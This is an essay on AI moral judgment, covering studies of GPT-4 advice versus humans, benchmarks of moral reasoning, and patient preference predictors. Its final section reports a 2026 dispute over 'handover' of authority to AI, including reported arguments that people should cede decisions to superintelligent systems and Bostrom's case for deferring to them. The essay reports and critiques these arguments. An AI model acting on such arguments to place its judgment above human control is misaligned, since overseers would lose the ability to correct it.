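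People preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and the virtue of the author, and found no clear difference in compassion, bias or emotion. The researchers report a large effect (r = 0.64), but this statistic mostly reflects how consistently people leaned toward GPT-4. The preference was modest. When asked which answer they agreed with more, people chose GPT-4's about two more times in ten than the student's (for example, five times to three, with no preference in the other two).

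Only seven participants guessed that a computer was involved before they were told. Once they knew, 80.1% of participants correctly identified the computer's answer in more than half of the pairs. Many cited its length and choice of words. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief.

In the example pair that Aharoni and colleagues print, both answers condemn the robbery, so someone who preferred GPT-4's answer was choosing the better explanation of the same verdict.

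In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues made a harder comparison, between GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier part of the study, 501 people preferred GPT-3.5's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans, by small margins. Participants in both parts could often tell which text came from the AI. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which explained some of its advantage.

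### How style affects ratings

A single rating of an answer reflects both what it recommends and how well it reads. Suppose a woman asks whether to tell her friend that the friend's husband is having an affair. One adviser writes two blunt sentences telling her to do it, and another writes three warm, well-organized paragraphs telling her not to. Readers with no firm view will probably prefer the second answer, but they might have liked the opposite advice just as much if it had been written the same way.

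Length helps because each additional reason may be the one a particular reader cares about. Confidence can help too, since readers may take it as a sign that the adviser knows the answer. A forecaster who is confidently wrong gets a bad Brier score when the predicted event doesn't happen, but no later event shows that a moral adviser was too confident.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, removed some of these differences. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate and used 20 dilemmas that he answered after the model's release. Their raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy. When raters scored one piece of advice at a time on a seven-point scale, the AI's advantage was 0.11 points (d = 0.08), which could easily be due to chance. When raters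 saw both pieces of advice and had to choose, they picked the AI's 57% of the time.

The ratings suggest that much of the advantage in the earlier studies came from style, though Meincke and colleagues used a different model and different people from Dillion's team. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that online workers reading quickly may reject advice that Appiah has thought about carefully and at length. The panel of experts helps answer this objection. They chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to show a preference either way. Terwiesch, one of the researchers, acknowledges that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

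In a second experiment, with 642 people, the researchers varied what participants knew:

| What participants saw | Share preferring the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the authors named | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the authors hidden | 46.3% |

Reading the AI's advice made people much more willing to take it. But the last two groups chose between the same texts, and people slightly preferred the AI's advice when the authors weren't named and Appiah's when they were. Naming the authors doesn't change the quality of the advice, so at least one of these results reflects something else.

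People who approve of individual answers also miss patterns that appear only across many. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a comparison between 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 13 moral dilemmas. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing. Someone who gets sensible advice on one dilemma can't notice this tendency. The comparison couldn't show whether the tendency is a defect or whether people are too eager to intervene.

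### Scoring the reasoning

Some researchers score a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an answer identifies who could be harmed or explains how it weighs competing duties. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, positive for things an answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. In a simplified case with weights of +3, +2 and −3, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third gets 6 of the 8 available points. Another language model marks the answers. Because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, the researchers also calculate a score that penalizes length.

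To check that the criteria didn't favor one side of a dilemma, two groups of experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases. Their average scores were almost identical, at 0.53 and 0.55. This is a strength in a test of reasoning, but it also means that the test can't detect a wrong verdict, because experts who argued for one would not have been marked down for it.

The scores also depend heavily on how strict the criteria are. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reexamined the test with newer models. They thought that 44% of the published criteria were too specific, since the test's own instructions ask for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The same answers then scored much higher:

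| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality considerably better than earlier results suggested. More direct evidence comes from another of their tests, in which they asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. The lists from three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers had included. The models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had not.

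The rewritten criteria are less convincing as a measure of how good the models are. Two of the tested models helped decide which criteria were unfair. A very small model also now scores about as well as the leading ones, so the test may have become too easy. Zhu and Lazar also note that nobody can say whether a score is better or worse than human unless people do the same analysis under the same conditions. Models are plainly able to list the relevant considerations, which is a real skill, but two people can accept the same list and disagree about which consideration should take priority.

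### Rewording the question

As with judges, disagreement can reveal a model's errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement". A model is inconsistent if it condemns a man for reading his sister's diary but excuses him when a researcher rephrases the question without changing the facts.

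*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed 2,939 scenarios in 11 ways and asked four models who was at fault. Overall, 12.4% of verdicts changed. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than asking the identical question again did. Telling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

These figures give a minimum error rate if each question has one right answer and the point of view doesn't matter morally. About 24 of 100 stories told from two points of view produced a reversal, and each reversal contains at least one error, so at least about 12% of the 200 verdicts were wrong. The second assumption is open to some doubt, because a sensible listener may trust a story less when the teller has something to hide.

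In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that adding emotional material with no bearing on the moral question also shifted models' judgments, by more than 30% in some cases, even when the right answer seemed fairly clear. They were following up psychological experiments in which background noise and the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to affect people's moral judgments.

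Newer models usually keep the same verdict when a scenario is simply paraphrased. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rate could differ from the measured one by about 20 percentage points. When the demographic details of the people in ten other scenarios were changed, GPT-5.5's verdict varied in two of the ten if it answered immediately and in one if it reasoned first. Stronger models released since then may well be more consistent.

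Passing such tests proves less than failing them, because a model's verdicts can be consistent and still all be wrong. Comparing versions of a model has the same limitation. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more supportive of sacrificing some people for a greater total benefit. If the new version contradicts the old one, one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show whether the new one is better.

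### Realist and constructivist replies

People who think machines could surpass humans at moral judgment have two main replies to the objection that no one can be better or worse at it.

*Moral realists* believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong in 1800 even where most people approved of it, and today's moral disputes have correct answers although no dataset contains them, just as a patient's mass is either malignant or benign even if nobody biopsies it. If so, a machine could be a better moral judge than any person, and people's agreement or approval is only a proxy for whether its verdicts are correct.

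Moral realism gives meaning to the claim that a model's moral judgment is better than people's, but provides little evidence for it. Researchers can test a model on questions that are no longer seriously disputed, and check its answers for contradictions and factual mistakes. They could also train a model only on texts written before 1800 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. If it did, that would be some reason to listen to the model when it disagreed with majority opinion today, especially if most of those texts defended slavery. But it would be only indirect evidence about a new question, such as how to treat animals or embryos. *Limitations of Computational Morality*, a 2026 paper, adds that the idea of an artificial moral expert assumes that moral expertise is possible. If it isn't, or if nobody can recognize it, people have no better claim to it than machines do. A realist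 can therefore reasonably consult a model that has passed these tests, but would need stronger evidence to let it overrule people on a disputed question.

*Constructivists* hold that a moral claim is correct because people would agree on it under good conditions, for example if they were informed and impartial and had time to think. Jiang and colleagues cite John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgments about particular cases. Rawls later argued that general principles should also be able to correct those judgments, and called the result of adjusting each to fit the other *reflective equilibrium*. Delphi's makers accept that it completes only the first half of this process. Its labels also fall far short of considered agreement, because they come from online workers reading one-line descriptions.

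Deliberation can change a majority's verdict substantially. Suppose the 70% who approved of an act in the earlier example hear from the people it affects, discuss it for a week and vote again, and approval falls to 35%. The constructivist judges a model against the second vote, so a model that predicts the first majority's verdict is wrong. Unlike the realist, the constructivist can test a model's accuracy directly, by having groups deliberate on a sample of questions and comparing their conclusions with the model's predictions.

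A model that had been shown to predict what people would agree on after deliberating might reasonably take over many individual verdicts, since few people can deliberate for a week about every decision. Somebody would still have to choose who deliberates, what they read and how much agreement is enough, and people would have to keep deliberating on new questions to check that the model was still accurate. Some constructivists would insist that the people affected actually take part, in which case even a perfect prediction of their agreement couldn't replace their participation.

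*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* distinguishes justifying a machine's moral verdicts from having the authority to apply them. One of its examples is MedEthEx, an early program that learned how to advise doctors from a single medical ethicist's judgments. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A hospital that relied on it would need a reason to think this ethicist was right, and another reason why patients who disagreed with her should have to accept her view.

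## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Doctors treating an unconscious patient often have a standard to follow that sentencing judges lack. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that most US states direct doctors to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. For example, a woman deciding whether her comatose husband should have dialysis has to go by what he would have said, even if she would want something different for him.

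*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a September 2026 paper, separates the factual question in this standard from the moral claim. The factual question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and the moral claim is that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. Anyone who accepts the moral claim can treat a value-laden decision as a prediction problem, and can compare a machine's predictions with those of relatives without knowing which treatment is best.

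### How well relatives predict

In a 2006 review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of surrogates' accuracy. In each study, patients read hypothetical scenarios in which they could no longer decide for themselves, and said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or CPR. Their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors did worse than surrogates.

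Many relatives overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment "rather" or "very" well, but 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner wanted CPR, and others said they had no idea.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients gave each answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug for an imaginary stroke, and they were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused it.

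A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if surrogates gave the same mix of answers but knew nothing about their own patient. Here it is 95.1%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18.

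### Guessing what most people want

Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose that of 1,000 patients in that condition, 750 would refuse treatment and 250 would want it, and that relatives predict correctly for 70% of each group.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Treated, but would have refused | Died, but wanted treatment |
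|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that never treats | 750 | 0 | 250 |
| Relatives | 700 | 225 | 75 |
| A rule that always treats | 250 | 750 | 0 |

The rule that never treats is the most accurate, but it is wrong for every patient who wanted treatment. Whether it is better than relying on the relatives depends on how bad each mistake is. If letting someone die against their wishes is *w* times as bad as keeping someone alive against their wishes, the relatives do less harm than either rule when *w* is between about 1.3 and 7. Even when the thing being predicted is a fact about a person, somebody has to weigh the errors, as with bail. An advantage here is that patients could also set the weight themselves, by saying in advance which mistake they would rather their doctors risk.

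Shalowitz and colleagues tested a slightly less crude rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. The researchers think both did well partly because the scenarios they had to leave out were harder. Since the rule used no information about the individual patient, the result is better evidence that surrogates add little than that anyone can predict patients' choices well.

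### Patient preference predictors

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that a patient with particular characteristics would want a treatment. For example, it might estimate that 80% of people like this patient would refuse a feeding tube.

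Critics objected that a person's wishes shouldn't be inferred from what similar people want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, 2024) responded by proposing a language model trained on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Developers could give the medical material more weight than, say, shopping history by training the model on it more times. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure they would be, and how much say they would want their family to have.

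Earp and colleagues illustrate the proposal with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor that used only demographics might indicate that most young women like her would refuse a feeding tube, while a personalized one might indicate from her own writing that she would have wanted it.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, published in May 2026, argues that such a predictor is unnecessary if the patient left evidence of her wishes and unhelpful if she didn't. This seems to overlook evidence that is informative but not decisive. S might have made dozens of passing remarks about illness and dependence in ten years of messages. The remarks wouldn't amount to an instruction, and her husband couldn't read through all the messages in time. It would take testing to find out whether a model could extract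 anything reliable from them.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues haven't answered that question yet. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say they have not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest thing to one came from Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others, two of whom had earlier criticized the proposal.

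*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used only demographic information, a second added the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added personal values and attitudes. All three did better than the participants' partners. The best model was right 70.6% of the time on people whose data it hadn't been trained on.

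The partners were not difficult to beat. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, puts their accuracy at around 58%. This figure probably counts "no idea" as a wrong answer. If so, about 68% of the partners who gave an answer were right, since Meier and colleagues found that 27.3% of partners in the same national survey were wrong. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% of people wanted CPR, so always guessing "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time. The best model is right for roughly seven more people in every 100 than this guess, which uses no information about the individual.

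*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested a task closer to what Earp's team proposes. The researchers used the real choices of people with a history of cancer to generate 50 artificial patients. Each faced 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. Given only five, it was 53% accurate, barely better than a coin flip. Artificial patients may be more predictable than real ones, but GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

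| Prediction | Accuracy | Simplest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, clot-dissolving drug | 96% | 97.5%, always guessing "yes" |
| Swiss partners, life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery | 81.3% | 94.6%, always guessing "no" |
| Swiss partners, CPR | About 58% | About 63%, always guessing "yes" |
| Best Swiss model, CPR | 70.6% | About 63%, always guessing "yes" |
| GPT-4, cancer treatment | 70.5% | 50%, flipping a coin |

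Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor only has to do better than relatives to be useful. In three of these rows, relatives did worse than giving every patient the same answer would have, so a predictor should have to beat that baseline too. The Swiss model did, by a modest margin. Its result is good evidence that a machine can predict one common preference somewhat better than partners do, but nobody has shown that a language model can do this from a real patient's emails and messages.

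### Why the ground truth is still partly missing

All these tests compare predictions with answers that people gave while they could still speak. Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can do the same for a patient who is already unconscious. There may be no record of what she wanted, and she can't be asked. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can't confirm the decision. If she recovers, she can be asked, but the illness may have changed her mind. They conclude that researchers should compare methods on hypothetical cases and, where possible, on people who are close to losing capacity.

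Hypothetical answers can differ from real wishes. The Swiss survey asked people about having a cardiac arrest in their current health, and someone who wants CPR now may not want it after a severe stroke. Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a June 2026 paper, cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If that rate applied to a single yes-or-no question, even a perfect record of patients' earlier answers would match their present wishes only about 70% of the time.

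Some people's answers about treatment depend on mistaken beliefs. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues asked 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over how likely a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside a hospital is to survive until discharge. Only 9.3% answered correctly, and they were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR than the rest. A model trained on such surveys is trained to predict people's answers, including those they give because they overestimate their chances. Respecting a patient's wishes might instead mean predicting what she would have said if she had known the odds, but then her recorded answer is the wrong one to train on.

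Nikola Biller-Andorno, a bioethicist, describes a similar problem on a BMJ blog. When her team tried to build a CPR predictor, they were unsure whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's file, the one the patient would have wanted, or the one the patient and a doctor would have agreed on after talking. These can differ, so a model could predict one well and another badly.

Some patients never had a settled preference. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by working through a series of scenarios. Nine changed at least one of their stated preferences over five rounds. After considering CPR in a particular situation, one participant sharply lowered the pain and cost they would accept. The sample is too small for the exact share to mean much, but the changes suggest that people partly work out what they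 want by being asked, so a patient who was never asked may have no settled preference to predict.

When nobody can tell what a patient would have chosen, doctors and relatives usually turn to her *best interests*. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines these as the option that most promotes her overall well-being. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest that predicted preferences could help with these decisions too. But someone would then have to weigh the prediction against other considerations.

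### Being predicted and choosing

The main argument for predictors is that following a patient's wishes respects her autonomy, and more accurate predictions would make it possible to follow them more often. Relatives also often find these decisions distressing, and a prediction could relieve them of some of the responsibility. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had been surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, which suggests that some relatives aren't trying to predict what the patient would choose.

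Some critics reply that an accurate prediction isn't enough. They think a decision respects a patient only if it comes from her own reasons, which a model that relies on her age and sex doesn't take into account. Personalization was meant to solve this, but according to Code & Cure, demographics such as age and sex were the strongest predictors in the Swiss study, stronger than people's stated values. If that is generally true, the most accurate model may rely heavily on the information that critics most object to.

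Starke (2024) raises a different concern, that language models can contradict themselves and don't seem to reason about a patient's values. Earp and colleagues warn against a double standard. If a daughter remembers her father saying he would never want a feeding tube, doctors would accept her report even if she didn't know why he felt that way. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either. This is a good reply to the demand that a predictor understand a patient's reasons, but it is less convincing as a reply to inconsistency, because a model's answers can't reflect a settled wish if they change when someone rewords the question.

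A deeper objection, from an abstract for the 2025 Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law conference, is that autonomy is valuable partly because people can work out which of their preferences to live by, as well as satisfy them. A 78-year-old woman who has accepted every treatment her doctors offered, mostly to please her children, might think over another operation and decide to refuse for the first time. A model trained on her past choices would predict that she would accept. Even if it happened to predict the refusal, she would not have made the decision herself.

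But an unconscious woman can't make the choice herself, and neither her children nor her doctors can make it for her in this sense. So the objection is stronger against using a predictor while patients can still speak. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, an October 2026 paper, says that inferred preferences must not replace a patient's own current account. The objection is also a reason to use the technology earlier, while the person is well. A model could draft an advance directive, the document in which people record their wishes, and she could correct it.

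### When patients want their relatives to decide

A patient may care about who decides as well as what they decide. She might want her husband to choose even if he is more likely than an algorithm to get it wrong, because she trusts him or because he will have to live with the result. Following the algorithm over his objection could then go against her wishes even if it correctly predicted the treatment she wanted.

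It is unclear how many people feel this way. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a May 2026 review, combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred their surrogates to decide, with a 95% interval from 17% to 90%. One study reported only 2%, and excluding it raised the estimate to 71%. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Both findings could be right, because the questions differed. Some people may want their family to decide mainly because they assume the family knows what they would choose.

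Earp and colleagues would make predictors voluntary and ask people in advance how much weight to give them. This answers the objection for anyone who responds, but most people don't complete advance directives, and many probably wouldn't answer this question. The surrogates in the interview study thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. Substituted judgment gives no reason to let surrogates overrule a patient who clearly wanted an algorithm to decide. But the worry about expensive care is a good reason not to let whoever pays for the care control the predictor.

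### Learning judgment from past choices

If a program can learn what a patient would choose, perhaps it could learn judgment more generally. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can work out payoffs, but they allow that researchers might study human judgment and program it into machines. They don't model how this would be done. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes one possible way. Its imagined application, CareDecider, would use past decisions about care to infer a patient's *utility function*, a formula for how much she values each outcome.

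Suppose a patient would pay $10,000 for a treatment that gives her six more months, but not for one that gives her three. If she values each month equally, a month is worth between about $1,700 and $3,300 to her. The program can then predict that she will decline a $20,000 treatment that gives her four months, because it costs $5,000 a month. This turns what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment into an estimate from data.

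Such a program might even do better than the people it learned from. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists five ways this could happen:

- **Noise:** it can give the average of many people's answers, without the variation among them.
- **Specialization:** it can answer each question like the people who know most about it.
- **Interpolation:** it can combine what different people know to answer questions that none of them could.
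- **Priors:** it may start with assumptions that fit the world better and find patterns people missed.
- **Tacit knowledge:** it can learn what people know but can't put into words, and use it in ways they can't.

In Cunningham's model, each question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the people the program imitates, and the program can get closer to that answer than they do. He adds that human performance defines success on some tasks. A sentence means what people generally take it to mean, so a program could interpret it better than one careless reader but not better than people in general. Likewise, a preference predictor can identify what a patient wants more accurately than her husband can, but not more accurately than she can herself, except by being more consistent than she is on a bad day.

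Imitation can also copy mistakes, as Thomsen warned about sentencing. Cunningham notes that a language model will answer questions about insects like an entomologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer.

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, a July 2026 paper, describes a system trained on intensive-care doctors' choices about imaginary patients. A doctor enters facts about a patient's age, illness, suffering and wishes, and the system estimates what share of the doctor's peers would continue treatment, withdraw it or try it for a limited time. If it estimates that 80% would withdraw treatment, a doctor who planned to continue has a reason to reconsider. But even if the estimate is accurate, the 80% could be wrong, for example if doctors tend to underestimate how many patients value life with a serious disability. Similarly, a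 statistical model can accurately predict a judge's decisions, and a moral verdict can agree with a crowd's, without those decisions or verdicts being good ones.

### Why the patient's case is different from a judge's

Substituted judgment rests on the moral claim that the right decision for an incapacitated patient is the one she would have made. On this view, predicting her choice helps others decide for her. People widely accept this claim about an adult's own medical treatment. Doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal of an operation, even if they think her reasons are foolish.

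A judge's decisions don't have that kind of authority. If she adds two years to a sentence for a foolish reason, the offender can appeal, because the sentence is supposed to follow the law and give him what he deserves, regardless of her preferences. An accurate model of her would add the two years too. Before using her predicted decisions as a standard, someone would have to show that she usually decides well, which is difficult without correct answers to check her decisions against.

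Even in medicine, the argument works only when the decision mainly concerns one patient. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed, and a program predicts perfectly that both would want it. The hospital still needs a fair way to choose between them, and it can't get one from either patient's wishes. A legislator is nearly always in the same position. A program could predict her vote perfectly, but her vote isn't right just because she would cast it. The program could instead predict what every voter wants, but when their wishes conflict, as Ann's, Ben's and Cara's did over three tax policies, somebody still has to choose how to combine them.

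## The 2026 dispute over handing public decisions to AI

Public decisions have no equivalent of the patient's own choice for a machine to predict. One argument for giving such decisions to a machine without scoring them is that we should trust the verdicts of a mind far better than ours, even where nobody can check them. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever trust a machine in this way.

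### What the AI companies' leaders said

In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published November 25, Mills (2026) reported on a disagreement over *superintelligence*, or AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. Her unnamed sources described a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that humanity should give such systems some power to make decisions. Some employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once autonomous cars are safer.

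The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks because setting an income tax has no agreed outcome measure like the number of crashes, which anyone can count and nearly everyone wants to reduce. Mills also doesn't estimate how many employees hold the view. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had often advocated human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

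Rival executives had already criticized the idea without naming Anthropic. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He thought a future with more human agency was possible, but probably not on the industry's "default path" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

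Amodei answered Axios the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI must be accountable to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought automating such tasks would save many lives but might need limits where it threatens jobs or where AI builds the next generation of AI. He added that people may prefer to do some things themselves.

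His critics cite several earlier remarks, which Mills collected:

| Occasion | What Amodei said | Task or governing? |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay | In one possible future economy, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people | Close to governing |
| Interview, November 2024 | AI systems will lead research projects and give orders to humans | Managing people at work |
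| New York Times interview, February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI | Mostly tasks |
| CBS interview, February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | A task, but one that includes choosing whom to kill |

Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if the decisions are worse as a result. His post addressed his earlier remark about weapons, although The Straits Times says it did not address his earlier remarks. He pointed out that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models control autonomous weapons, despite legal threats. He didn't explain his remark about distributing resources, which fits his distinction least well. However, he had offered that idea as a possibility and said the distribution could be derived from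 human values.

The distinction is also hard to apply to the everyday decisions of courts and governments. A computer is completing a task when it adds up a legislature's published sentencing weights, but it is governing if it also chooses those weights. A system that simply recommends a suitable sentence may be doing both without anyone noticing.

Castro writes that Axios stood by its report. The two accounts are compatible, because Mills described the beliefs of some employees and Amodei described his own. In *Being Against Handoverism*, a December 4 roundup, Zvi Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said publicly, though he wondered what democratic control would mean in practice. He also reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, disavowed handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, published a day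 later, Williams (2026) considers it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company.

All the executives had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier, and its rivals benefit from seeming to be on the public's side. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

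### Deferring to a better-informed mind

None of these executives defended handing over government. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wanted AI to describe each candidate's future rather than pick one, has gone further. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it fully shared their aims, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

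The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason to trust AI's judgment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarizes his argument that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. We can apply this principle without knowing the correct answer to a question, much as we can trust a doctor about an illness we know nothing about because she has been right about others.

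To justify letting the system make public decisions, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system is right more often than people on questions whose answers we can check.
2. Its advantage carries over to questions whose answers we can't check, including which aims matter and how much.
3. It honestly reports what it believes.
4. If its opinion is more likely to be right, people have a reason to obey it.

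The first premise is already true in some fields and could soon be true in many more. The second is partly plausible, because most public decisions depend on facts as well as values. A system that better predicts how a tax will affect wages removes one source of error, even if it has no special insight into fairness.

Suppose a decision is right only if someone both predicts its effects correctly and weighs them correctly, and that success at one is independent of success at the other. Suppose also that people predict correctly 80% of the time and weigh correctly 75% of the time, so they decide correctly 60% of the time. A machine that predicts correctly 95% of the time needs to weigh correctly only about 63% of the time to match them, so it can be worse than people at weighing effects and still make better decisions. If it weighs correctly only 55% of the time, it decides correctly 52% of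 the time, which is worse than people. Researchers can measure how often the machine predicts correctly, but nobody knows how to measure how often it weighs effects correctly.

They could still collect some evidence about whether the advantage carries over by training a system on subjects such as physics and economics, then testing it on history or medicine with the answers hidden until it had replied. An advantage across many unfamiliar subjects would be a reason to expect one in the next. But every subject in the test would have answers, and moral questions may not have any. Someone who thinks moral questions have no correct answers independent of people's views would also reject the second premise, or apply it only to predictions of those views.

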